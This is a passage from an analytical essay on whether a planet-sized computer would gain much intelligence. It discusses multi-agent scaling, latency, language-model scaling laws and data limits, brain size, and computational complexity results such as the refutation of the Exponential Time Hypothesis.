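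But Wang and colleagues also found evidence against Naam's distinction. In most of their experiments with teams, ten agents shared a forum where they could post notes. On one machine-learning task, a team of ten averaged 79, while the best of ten separate agents scored only 69 with the same computing time. Eight of the twelve tasks showed the same pattern. Sharing discoveries let the agents reach results they probably would not have reached alone, whereas giving a single agent 12 hours instead of six raised its average on the machine-learning task by less than a point.

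How the agents were organised mattered more than how many there were. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of a hundred by between 8 and 30 per cent on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both, and single teams got worse when they grew from 64 agents to a hundred. Putting one agent in charge of assigning the work also made teams worse. If this holds at larger scales, a planet-sized machine would work best as many small groups of agents, each of which would fit easily inside one data centre.

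Other results are more favourable to large groups. *AIRA_2* (2026), which studies agents that do AI research, reports smooth and predictable gains from adding agents and time, though with diminishing returns. But its prediction formula is built to approach a perfect score as the number of agents grows, so its good fit within the tested range is no evidence about a million agents. *Agent swarm*, a page by Doubleword, a company that sells AI computing, cites a February 2026 report by the developer Moonshot. In that report, a model trained to direct a swarm finished 4.5 times faster than a single agent and scored 17.8 points higher on a test of web research.

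The most impressive counterexample is an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI published in September 2026 after the problem had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down in finite time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the effort took 10,000 agents 88 hours, or about a hundred years of work for a single agent. Without a comparison run using the same model and a hundred agents, it is hard to know how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the model. But even if the extra agents only added speed, they did in four days what would have taken a single agent a century, which in practice means a single agent couldn't have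 solved the problem.

Naam's distinction therefore works best for problems that today's models could not solve in any number of attempts. The distinction also matters for the explosion hypothesis, because more AI researchers speed up progress only if they can work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that growth models usually assume society can use any amount of research effort at once, and argues that forecasts also need to consider how quickly that ability improves.

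### Fast parts in a slow whole

The human brain works as one despite its slow signals, but this is weak evidence against the argument from latency because the brain's parts are slow too. Nerve fibres carry signals at roughly one to a hundred metres per second, so a signal can take over a tenth of a second to cross the brain, longer than light takes to go halfway round the Earth. But a neuron fires at most a few hundred times per second, so it can fire only some tens of times while even a slow signal crosses the brain. A two-gigahertz chip would go through 85 million cycles while a signal crossed the Earth. To keep the brain's ratio of crossing time to cycle time, a machine built from such chips could be only a few metres across.

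A planet-sized machine could instead run its parts more slowly. At the pace of neurons, it could be about as well integrated as a brain and much larger. The reversible computer that would fill the planet is an intermediate case. To limit its heat, each part would run at about 1/11,000 of full speed, so a signal would cross the machine in under 8,000 cycles. The faster the parts run, the more work they have to do between messages from distant parts.

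*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting where about 25 researchers discussed this problem for much larger machines made of swarms of computers around stars or giant black holes. The delays would be about ten minutes around a star like the Sun and could be years around a black hole. The participants thought latency might matter more than power in determining whether such a swarm is a single intelligence or a loose federation. In their preferred design, "map locally, reduce rarely", each neighbourhood does as much as possible by itself, and the whole swarm synchronises only when the results require it. Bulk data could travel on physical storage, since a courier carrying enough of it can deliver more data per year than a radio link.

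The result would be a mind that thinks at several speeds. Fast local systems would work independently, coordinators would combine their results, and a slow global layer would set goals for the faster ones. The report records expert discussion and contains no experiments, but the design resembles how DiLoCo trains a model.

On Earth, the fast parts could be quite large. A patch of surface that receives a gigawatt of sunlight, averaged over day and night, covers about three square kilometres. A signal crosses it through fibre in about nine microseconds, the same delay that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume inside a data centre. Each patch could therefore work as tightly as today's largest computers, and the global layer could still send a query to the far side of the planet and receive a reply five times a second, far faster than any human organisation could.

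Curtis and colleagues suggest that there may be no maximum size for a coherent mind, as long as its architecture adapts to the growing delays. They also describe an incoherent version, more like an ecosystem, in which the parts sometimes compete and share little more than a way to communicate. If patches learned different things between exchanges, the machine would tend towards incoherence, for much the same reason that Reddy's copies drifted apart. It would need regular correction to remain one mind.

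## What larger networks and larger brains have gained

Keeping a planet-sized machine working as one would be worth the effort only if the extra computation made it better at tasks. Language models provide the best evidence that it would, because they have become better at predicting text by a fairly regular amount each time researchers used more compute to train them. The evidence from brains is much weaker, partly because larger brains usually differ from smaller ones in more than size.

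### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the model's size, data and training compute.

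*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss follows a power law in the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), in the amount of text and in compute, provided that nothing else limits the model. In a power law, each doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor, which was 0.95 for parameters. For a tenfold increase in compute, the paper recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

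Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this advice undervalued data. The adjustments to a model should shrink towards the end of training, on a schedule that matches the length of the run. Kaplan's group had used one schedule for every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be and distorted the comparison between more text and more parameters. Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula

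*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

- *L* is the loss of the trained model.
- *N* is its number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what people will write.
- *A*/*N*ᵅ is the extra loss that comes from having a finite model.
- *B*/*D*ᵝ is the extra loss that comes from having finite data.

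The constants *A* and *B* set the size of the two extra losses, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink. The two losses together are the reducible error.

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should both grow roughly with the square root of compute. They tested this against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.

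The formula has held up better than the values first fitted to it in 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. The 2022 values matched the data poorly, and their margins of error were so narrow that achieving them would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original software had stopped searching for the best fit too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset.

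The correction did not change the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The 2022 values implied about 70, although Chinchilla had used 20, and the corrected values give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio hardly changes with compute because it grows as compute to the power (α − β)/(α + β), which is close to zero when α and β are nearly equal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies now often go far above 20 because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

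### Ten more orders of magnitude

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The planet-sized machine could perform 10³⁶ FLOP in three months, or nearly three times that on the newest chips. If all of it could somehow go into a single run, that would be almost ten orders of magnitude more than Grok 4's.

When compute *C* is split in the best way between parameters and text, the reducible error is proportional to 1/*C*ᵏ, where *k* = αβ/(α + β). The exponent *k* is about 0.155 with the 2022 values and 0.178 with the corrected ones, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible error. The table shows the effect of ten such increases.

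| | 2022 values | Corrected values |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible error shrinks | 35-fold | 61-fold |
| Data grows | 270,000-fold | 75,000-fold |
| Loss at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Loss at 5 × 10³⁶ FLOP | 1.70 | 1.82 |
| Loss that can never go away (*E*) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The simple rule that model and data should grow equally would call for 100,000 times more data.

Cutting the reducible error thirtyfold or sixtyfold would lower the total loss by only 2.5 to 4.3 per cent, because little reducible error is left. With the corrected values, the typical probability that the model gives to the actual next token would rise from 15.5 to 16.2 per cent. A model that close to the irreducible loss would be an almost ideal predictor of human writing, and might need remarkable abilities to get there. But it couldn't get much better at prediction however large it grew, so any claim that intelligence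 grows with size "without limit" has to rely on some other measure.

### Where the data would come from

By the corrected formula, the planetary run needs about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since updated) estimates that the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, holds about 3.1 × 10¹⁵ tokens of text. Images and video might add the equivalent of 1.65 × 10¹⁵. Together, these are less than a five-hundredth of what the run needs. People uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and at that rate it would take 5,000 to 15,000 years to write the rest.

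Much of the web is also too poor to be worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues put the usable stock at about 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens, after allowing for quality and for training on good text several times. They expect the largest models to need all of it between 2026 and 2032. That is enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, only a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. Beyond this point, a developer could still enlarge the model, but the data term would stop shrinking. Even an infinitely large model would have about a fifth of the reducible error that the corrected formula gives for a run of Grok 4's size. Without new data, the planet's last eight orders of magnitude would therefore achieve very little.

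*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) points out that the classical scaling laws assume a free supply of fresh text. One way around the shortage is to have a model rewrite existing documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) limited models to five billion tokens of natural text. A model with three billion parameters got worse after more than three passes through this text. It did better when rewrites made up part of its training text, even though the model that wrote them was the same size and had been trained on only the same five billion tokens.

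In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained a model partly on rewrites from a model trained with about ten times as much compute. The new model predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, so a rewriter's ability doesn't strictly limit what models trained on its rewrites can learn. The largest of these runs used 10²² FLOP, more than fourteen orders of magnitude below the planetary run.

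Producing enough synthetic text would take a manageable amount of compute. For a model with *N* parameters, generating a token takes about 2*N* FLOP and training on it takes 6*N*, so a model could write a training set for another of its size with about a third of the compute used in training. It is much less clear how much new information that text would contain. A model that rewrites a document can make explicit what the document implies, but it can't supply the result of an experiment that nobody has done. Synthetic text is more promising in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a program to determine which of the model's attempts worked. For most other subjects, a planet-sized machine would also need sensors, laboratories and time to wait for results.

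### How far the fit can be trusted

One of the main experiments behind the 2022 formula covered budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a range of less than three orders of magnitude. Training Chinchilla with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP then confirmed the formula's recommendation. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and that the best model size seemed to curve away from a power law at high budgets. They warned of significant uncertainty in extrapolating over many orders of magnitude.

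Short extrapolations are often accurate. Roberts and colleagues predicted the loss of a training run 33 times larger than those they had fitted and were off by 1.1 per cent. However, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a total improvement of only 2.5 per cent for a planet-sized machine, so even a 1.1 per cent error would matter.

The uncertainty about *E* is worse. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, while their formula predicts a reducible error of only 0.047 for a run of Grok 4's size. The data barely determine how much reducible error the largest models have left, so we can't use them to estimate how much of it a planet-sized machine would remove.

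Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much the predictions of equally good fits can differ. They took four published sets of training runs, found curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard method's curve, and extended them to 300 times the largest compute in the set. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this spread arose because the standard method failed to find the best fit. But on an artificial dataset, the estimates from two curves with errors within one per cent of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. These extrapolations covered two and a half orders of magnitude, a quarter of the number needed to reach a planet-sized machine.

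*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the Chinchilla formula predicts less accurately as the gap in compute widens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different conditions can produce different slopes. The slope could flatten long before planetary scale, or a new method could make it steeper.

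### From better prediction to greater ability

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two claims that people often merge when they say that scaling works. The weak scaling hypothesis is that prediction error falls as a power law in compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the error falls. The usual argument for connecting them is that to predict text very well, a model has to capture the processes that produced it. For instance, a system that can follow a proof can predict its last line much more easily.

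Gopher and Chinchilla show that a small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00 and Chinchilla 1.97, a difference of 1.3 per cent, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict or purely a matter of chance, and the few that require knowledge or reasoning hardly affect the average loss. The planet's 2.5 per cent could therefore bring a large gain in ability, but we can't calculate how large from the loss formula.

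Abilities also sometimes seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. Suppose a sum has a ten-token answer and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 50 per cent of the time solves about 0.1 per cent of such sums. At 80 per cent per token it solves about 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent about 60 per cent, so steady improvement in predicting each token looks like a sudden leap in arithmetic. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work in which such leaps disappeared once the researchers gave partial credit.

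They conclude that the weak hypothesis is testable but uninteresting, and that the strong one isn't testable because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. This is true of a hypothesis that includes unpredictability in its definition. But a forecast that specifies a benchmark, a score and an amount of compute in advance can turn out to be wrong, and anyone defending the size hypothesis could make one.

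Smooth loss curves are also poor evidence against large changes in ability. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that AI progress shows diminishing returns and no sign of an explosion. It cites a smooth loss curve and annual gains on MMLU, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But El Louadi calculated the curve from compute figures and Kaplan's power law, so it could hardly have shown a break, and gains on MMLU have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent.

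### What raised the scores in 2025 and 2026

Models reach nearly the maximum score on individual benchmarks within a few years, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which puts the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale without assuming that ability rises with compute. Whether that scale measures intelligence is a separate question. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

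The best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. By Altman's logarithmic rule, this steady growth should raise intelligence by the same amount each year. If the index is a fair measure, something other than the long-run growth in training compute must have caused the acceleration.

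Progress also comes from better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows roughly three- to fourfold a year, so the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. If hardware contributes a factor of five each year and methods a factor of three, methods account for about 40 per cent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. At a threefold gain each year, 21 years of better methods would match the ten orders of magnitude gained from a planet-sized machine, though nobody knows whether methods can keep improving for that long.

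*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates much faster gains between 2023 and 2025, of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. That would raise the share of progress that comes from better methods to about 60 to 70 per cent. The estimate concerns how quickly later models reach a level that others have already reached. A commenter on the post said it may be too high because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, test questions may leak into training data, and newer models are more likely to have been trained in reasoning. Reasoning models often do more computation per answer, which a comparison of training computation leaves out.

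That additional computation is the most likely reason for the acceleration. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers use it to teach models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which increases the computation needed for inference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer inference and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

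One of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on conditions like these. If so, some of the acceleration comes from practice on particular kinds of work, and a larger machine would need more tasks suitable for training as well as more chips.

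### The dispute over scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in November 2025 that this supply of ideas and tasks had become the main problem. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment. More data, more compute and a larger model would reliably give a better result, but the text will run out. Sutskever agreed that a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but didn't believe it would transform everything.

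His deeper complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while another practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. Reinforcement learning can make this worse if developers choose training tasks to resemble the tests. It also uses a lot of compute for each lesson, since a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a single score.

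Scaling did better over the following year than this picture might suggest. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 12 points in ten months, and 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Models that once seemed unable to fix a bug without reintroducing an earlier one now do original mathematics. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 survey of the dispute, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

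But these gains don't settle the dispute. At fivefold growth a year, training compute has risen only about fivefold since the interview and won't reach the hundredfold increase Sutskever had in mind until late 2028. Much of the progress came from using compute in new ways, which he would count as research. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. The companies pursuing other approaches mostly want machines that learn from less data. Transformer contrasts the 50 supervised hours a learner driver needs in Florida with the 200 million miles Waymo's self-driving cars have covered.

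Learning from less data would be extremely valuable for a planet-sized machine, because it would have ten more orders of magnitude of compute but perhaps only two more of usable text. If Sutskever is right that people have a much better way to generalise, finding it would improve the machine more than covering another continent with chips.

### Bigger brains

Brains provide some evidence about size that doesn't depend on today's methods. In humans, larger brains go with slightly higher test scores. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the correlation as about 0.3, while Jakob Pietschnig and his co-authors found 0.24 when they pooled 88 studies in 2015. At 0.24, brain volume accounts for about six per cent of the variation in scores. Even that may not be an effect of size, since good nutrition and freedom from parasites in childhood could increase both brain size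 and test scores.

Comparisons between species are harder to interpret. An elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a human's, and a sperm whale's about six times as much. Counting neurons helps explain why the elephant isn't more intelligent than we are. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons to our 86 billion, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Its cerebral cortex, the outer layer that does most of the reasoning and planning, has about 6 billion, while ours has 16 billion. However, the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as we do, and nobody has seen signs of a matching advantage in intelligence. Scaling laws compare networks of different sizes that are built the same way, whereas whales and humans have had very different bodies, senses and ways of life for tens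 of millions of years.

Human evolution is a fairer comparison, because our brains look like chimpanzee brains enlarged to about four times the size. Yudkowsky doesn't think size alone explains the difference in intelligence. If it did, evolution could probably have produced human intelligence much faster, since organs can change size quickly under strong selection. He concludes that most of the improvement came from better "algorithms", meaning better ways of using the neurons, but he also argues that these made larger brains more worthwhile.

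Yudkowsky's argument concerns how evolution allocates a limited supply of energy. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let a slightly smaller brain do the same work, and extra neurons brought little additional thinking or extra thinking brought few additional surviving children, the brain should shrink and leave more energy for other uses, such as the immune system. Instead, our ancestors' brains kept growing. Yudkowsky infers that larger brains were still bringing significant gains, and that each step in intelligence didn't require exponentially more hardware.

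The inference has several weak points, some of which Yudkowsky raises himself. It concerns surviving offspring, and being slightly cleverer than a rival may lead to many more of them even if the thinking is only slightly better. Meat and cooking may have made more energy available, in which case brains could have grown without using their neurons any better. Much of humanity's advantage over chimpanzees also comes from language and from knowledge that accumulates across generations, and a species may gain these only once. Brains then stopped growing, and Neanderthals may have had larger ones than ours. The limits of childbirth might explain why ours didn't grow further, but so might diminishing returns.

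A fourfold increase is also only 0.6 orders of magnitude, a very short range from which to predict the effects of an increase of ten orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky says he knows relatively little about returns to size. He points out that the mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than an average scientist, though his brain wasn't even twice as large, and that a brain 25 per cent larger than average can't be enough for superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large.

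## Which problems yield to more computation

How much a bigger brain or machine gains also depends on the problem. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 legal positions, so a laptop can find the best move in each, and two perfect players always draw. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In 2007, after 18 years of work with up to 200 computers at a time, Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play in draughts also ends in a draw. Even a planet-sized machine could do no better than draw against the group's program.

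### Search, weather and clinical trials

Exhaustive search can always use more computation, but it gains very little from it. Suppose a program has to find values for *n* yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of rules, and it tries every combination until one works. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra variable doubles the work. At 10²¹ operations per second, roughly the speed of a gigawatt site full of H100s, the program could try every combination of 70 variables in a second, if each trial took one operation. At 10⁷⁵ per second, the quantum limit for the Earth's whole mass, it could try every combination of 249. Making the machine 10⁵⁴ times faster therefore adds only about 180 variables (54 × log₂ 10 ≈ 179). The more realistic planet-sized machine, with H100 servers running on sunlight, would add 27.

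Encryption relies on these poor returns. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and the sunlit planet would need about 3 × 10⁴⁰ years to try them all.

Weather is hard to predict for a different reason. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that a small error in today's measurements grows by a roughly constant factor each day. If the error starts at δ and doubles every *d* days, it reaches the largest tolerable size Δ after

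*t* = *d* log₂(Δ/δ).

With errors doubling every two days, each further day of forecast needs about 1.4 times the precision, and 30 further days need 33,000 times. A weather model divides the air into boxes, and halving their width in all three dimensions, with time steps half as long, takes 16 times as much calculation. If that also halved the starting error, the sunlit planet, with 170 million times as much computation as a gigawatt site, could forecast about two weeks further ahead. The real gain would be smaller, because finer boxes don't measure today's weather any better, and errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones. Edward Lorenz, who founded the study of chaos in weather, argued in 1969 that this faster growth sets a limit on forecasts that no improvement in precision could overcome.

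Some questions need new observations. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from an illness from 10 per cent to 9. Researchers need about 27,000 patients, half of them taking the drug, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The records of the first 200 patients contain too little information to show reliably whether the drug works, however long a computer analyses them. A better computer could help design the drug or choose a more informative trial. It could even replace the trial with a simulation if biologists understood the body well enough, but that understanding would have to come from observations.

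### P versus NP

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. More hardware helps a lot with these problems. If the work grows with the cube of the length, the sunlit planet can handle inputs about 550 times as long as a gigawatt site can.

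NP is the class of problems where a proposed solution is easy to check, even if it is hard to find. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. But three billion users form about 10²²²⁹ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

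The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check (the class NP) is also easy to solve (the class P). Thousands of problems in NP are NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. One is 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for yes-or-no variables that satisfy a set of rules, each mentioning at most three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Like most of his colleagues, Fortnow believes that P and NP differ, but he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime from a person or a machine.

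### McDermott's argument

In 2012 the computer scientist Drew McDermott used P versus NP to argue against an intelligence explosion. He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who expected people to build AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott formalized this as a requirement that each round of improvement produce a program that solves, in polynomial time, every solvable problem of a certain size in an NP-complete class, with the size increasing each round. If P differs from NP, no method can keep doing this, so no extendible method exists.

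Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, agreed that P probably differs from NP but replied that McDermott's definition is far too strict, because an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people. People can't solve every large NP-complete problem either, but they can still design computers. McDermott accepted the reply when Muehlhauser sent it to him.

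McDermott also doubted that any method can be extended without limit, whatever the answer to P versus NP. In his reply to critics, *The Singularity*, Chalmers says his argument needs only a small extension, from human-level AI to something slightly better. After that, he expects the more intelligent systems to find new methods. This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves open how much harder each new method is to find than the last.

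### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer who can draw examples of situations paired with suitable behaviour, and who must find a program of limited size that chooses suitable behaviour somewhat more often than chance. A learning method that could always do this in polynomial time could also be used to solve NP-complete problems quickly. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

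Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the introduction to the impossibility proof discusses examples of human behaviour, whereas the proof itself allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Such a source could be a cipher with a hidden key, designed to make its output unpredictable. Showing that no method can learn every such source doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

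A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely, explain what makes human behaviour hard to learn, and allow for each learning method being better at finding some patterns than others. Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can do this, but he agrees with his opponents that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. Language models predict human writing far better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the strong reading of the theorem, although writing is only part of what people do.

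### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P differing from NP wouldn't imply that 3-SAT takes exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that for some constant *c* > 0, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest inputs with *n* variables. Researchers used it to derive lower bounds for many other problems.

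AI models refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. An OpenAI model independently found another. Fortnow explains OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the number of steps is at most 2 raised to the power

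*Cn* log log *n* / √(log *n*),

where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, this exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*, so it eventually falls below *cn* for every fixed *c*.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one form of the algorithm with on/off switches. If 100 switches divide into two groups of 50, and no rule involves switches from both groups, a program can count the valid settings of each group and multiply the two counts. That takes 2⁵¹ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard problems don't divide this neatly, so the algorithm changes the rules until the problem almost divides, then works back to the original problem.

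Suppose three switches must obey two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. If we replace switch 2 in the second rule with a mixture, (1 − *T*) times switch 2 plus *T* times switch 3, the count becomes 5 − 2*T*. At *T* = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the problem splits into two independent parts and the count is easily found as 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, and following the line back to *T* = 0 gives the true count of 5. Larger problems produce more complicated curves, which need more points and more information about how the curve changes at each point. This information takes the most computation, because it depends on both groups again.

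Neither algorithm helps with any problem that a computer could store. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (rules). Majdoddin (2026) improves Anthropic's algorithm in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* and calculates the input size at which its proven bound beats the best earlier methods. For counting solutions with one clause per variable, that size is about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, down from 2³³⁸⁵⁸. The Earth's entire mass, used as memory at the physical limit, could hold only about 2²⁴⁹ bits.

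Older methods for 3-SAT allow a better comparison between the gains from better algorithms and those from better hardware. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, the best guaranteed method before October took about 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables. The table shows how many variables each machine could handle in a second, ignoring overheads not included in the step counts.

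| Machine | Trying every combination | 1.307ⁿ method |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt site, 10²¹ operations per second | 70 | 181 |
| Earth's sunlight with H100 servers | 97 | 250 |
| Mass of the Earth at the quantum limit | 249 | 645 |

On the gigawatt site, the better method adds 111 variables, about four times as many as covering the planet with servers would. An AI system that discovers methods like this could therefore achieve more on some problems than one that builds data centres.

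The refutation leaves P versus NP open, because the new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time. They also don't speed up the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities), because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The lower bounds derived from ETH may still be true, but ETH no longer supports them. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) discusses weaker assumptions that could replace ETH, including the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which the new algorithms don't contradict.

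Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that anyone was unlikely to disprove assumptions of this kind soon. He named the strong form of ETH, which has now been disproved too. The arguments of McDermott and van Rooij's group also depend on an unproved assumption, P ≠ NP, but it is much weaker than ETH and therefore safer.

### Typical cases and approximate answers

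A problem is hard in the worst case if every method is slow on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare. Among randomly generated 3-SAT problems, the difficult ones cluster around 4.26 rules per variable. With far fewer rules almost every problem has a solution, and with far more almost none does, so counting the rules usually gives the right yes-or-no answer.

Problems from engineering also have structure that a program can use. Most modern 3-SAT programs rely on conflict-driven clause learning. When a partial guess leads to a contradiction, the program identifies the choices that caused it and adds a rule forbidding that combination, which can eliminate a vast number of other guesses at once. Such programs routinely solve problems from chip design with hundreds of thousands of variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm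 behind the ETH refutation will never beat these programs.

An approximate answer is often good enough. For a travelling salesman problem with 1.9 million of the world's towns and cities, researchers have found a route that is provably within about 0.05 per cent of the shortest. A delivery company with a route that close to the shortest would lose more fuel to one wrong traffic forecast than it could save by improving the route further.

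Approximation also has limits. Suppose a company wants to choose as few Facebook users as possible so that every friendship includes at least one of them. It can repeatedly find a friendship in which neither person has been chosen, and choose both. This method never selects more than twice the minimum number. The unique games conjecture implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably better ratio than two, unless P equals NP. An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in 2026, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). But this limit, too, applies to guarantees for every possible network, and a program may do much better on Facebook's actual network.

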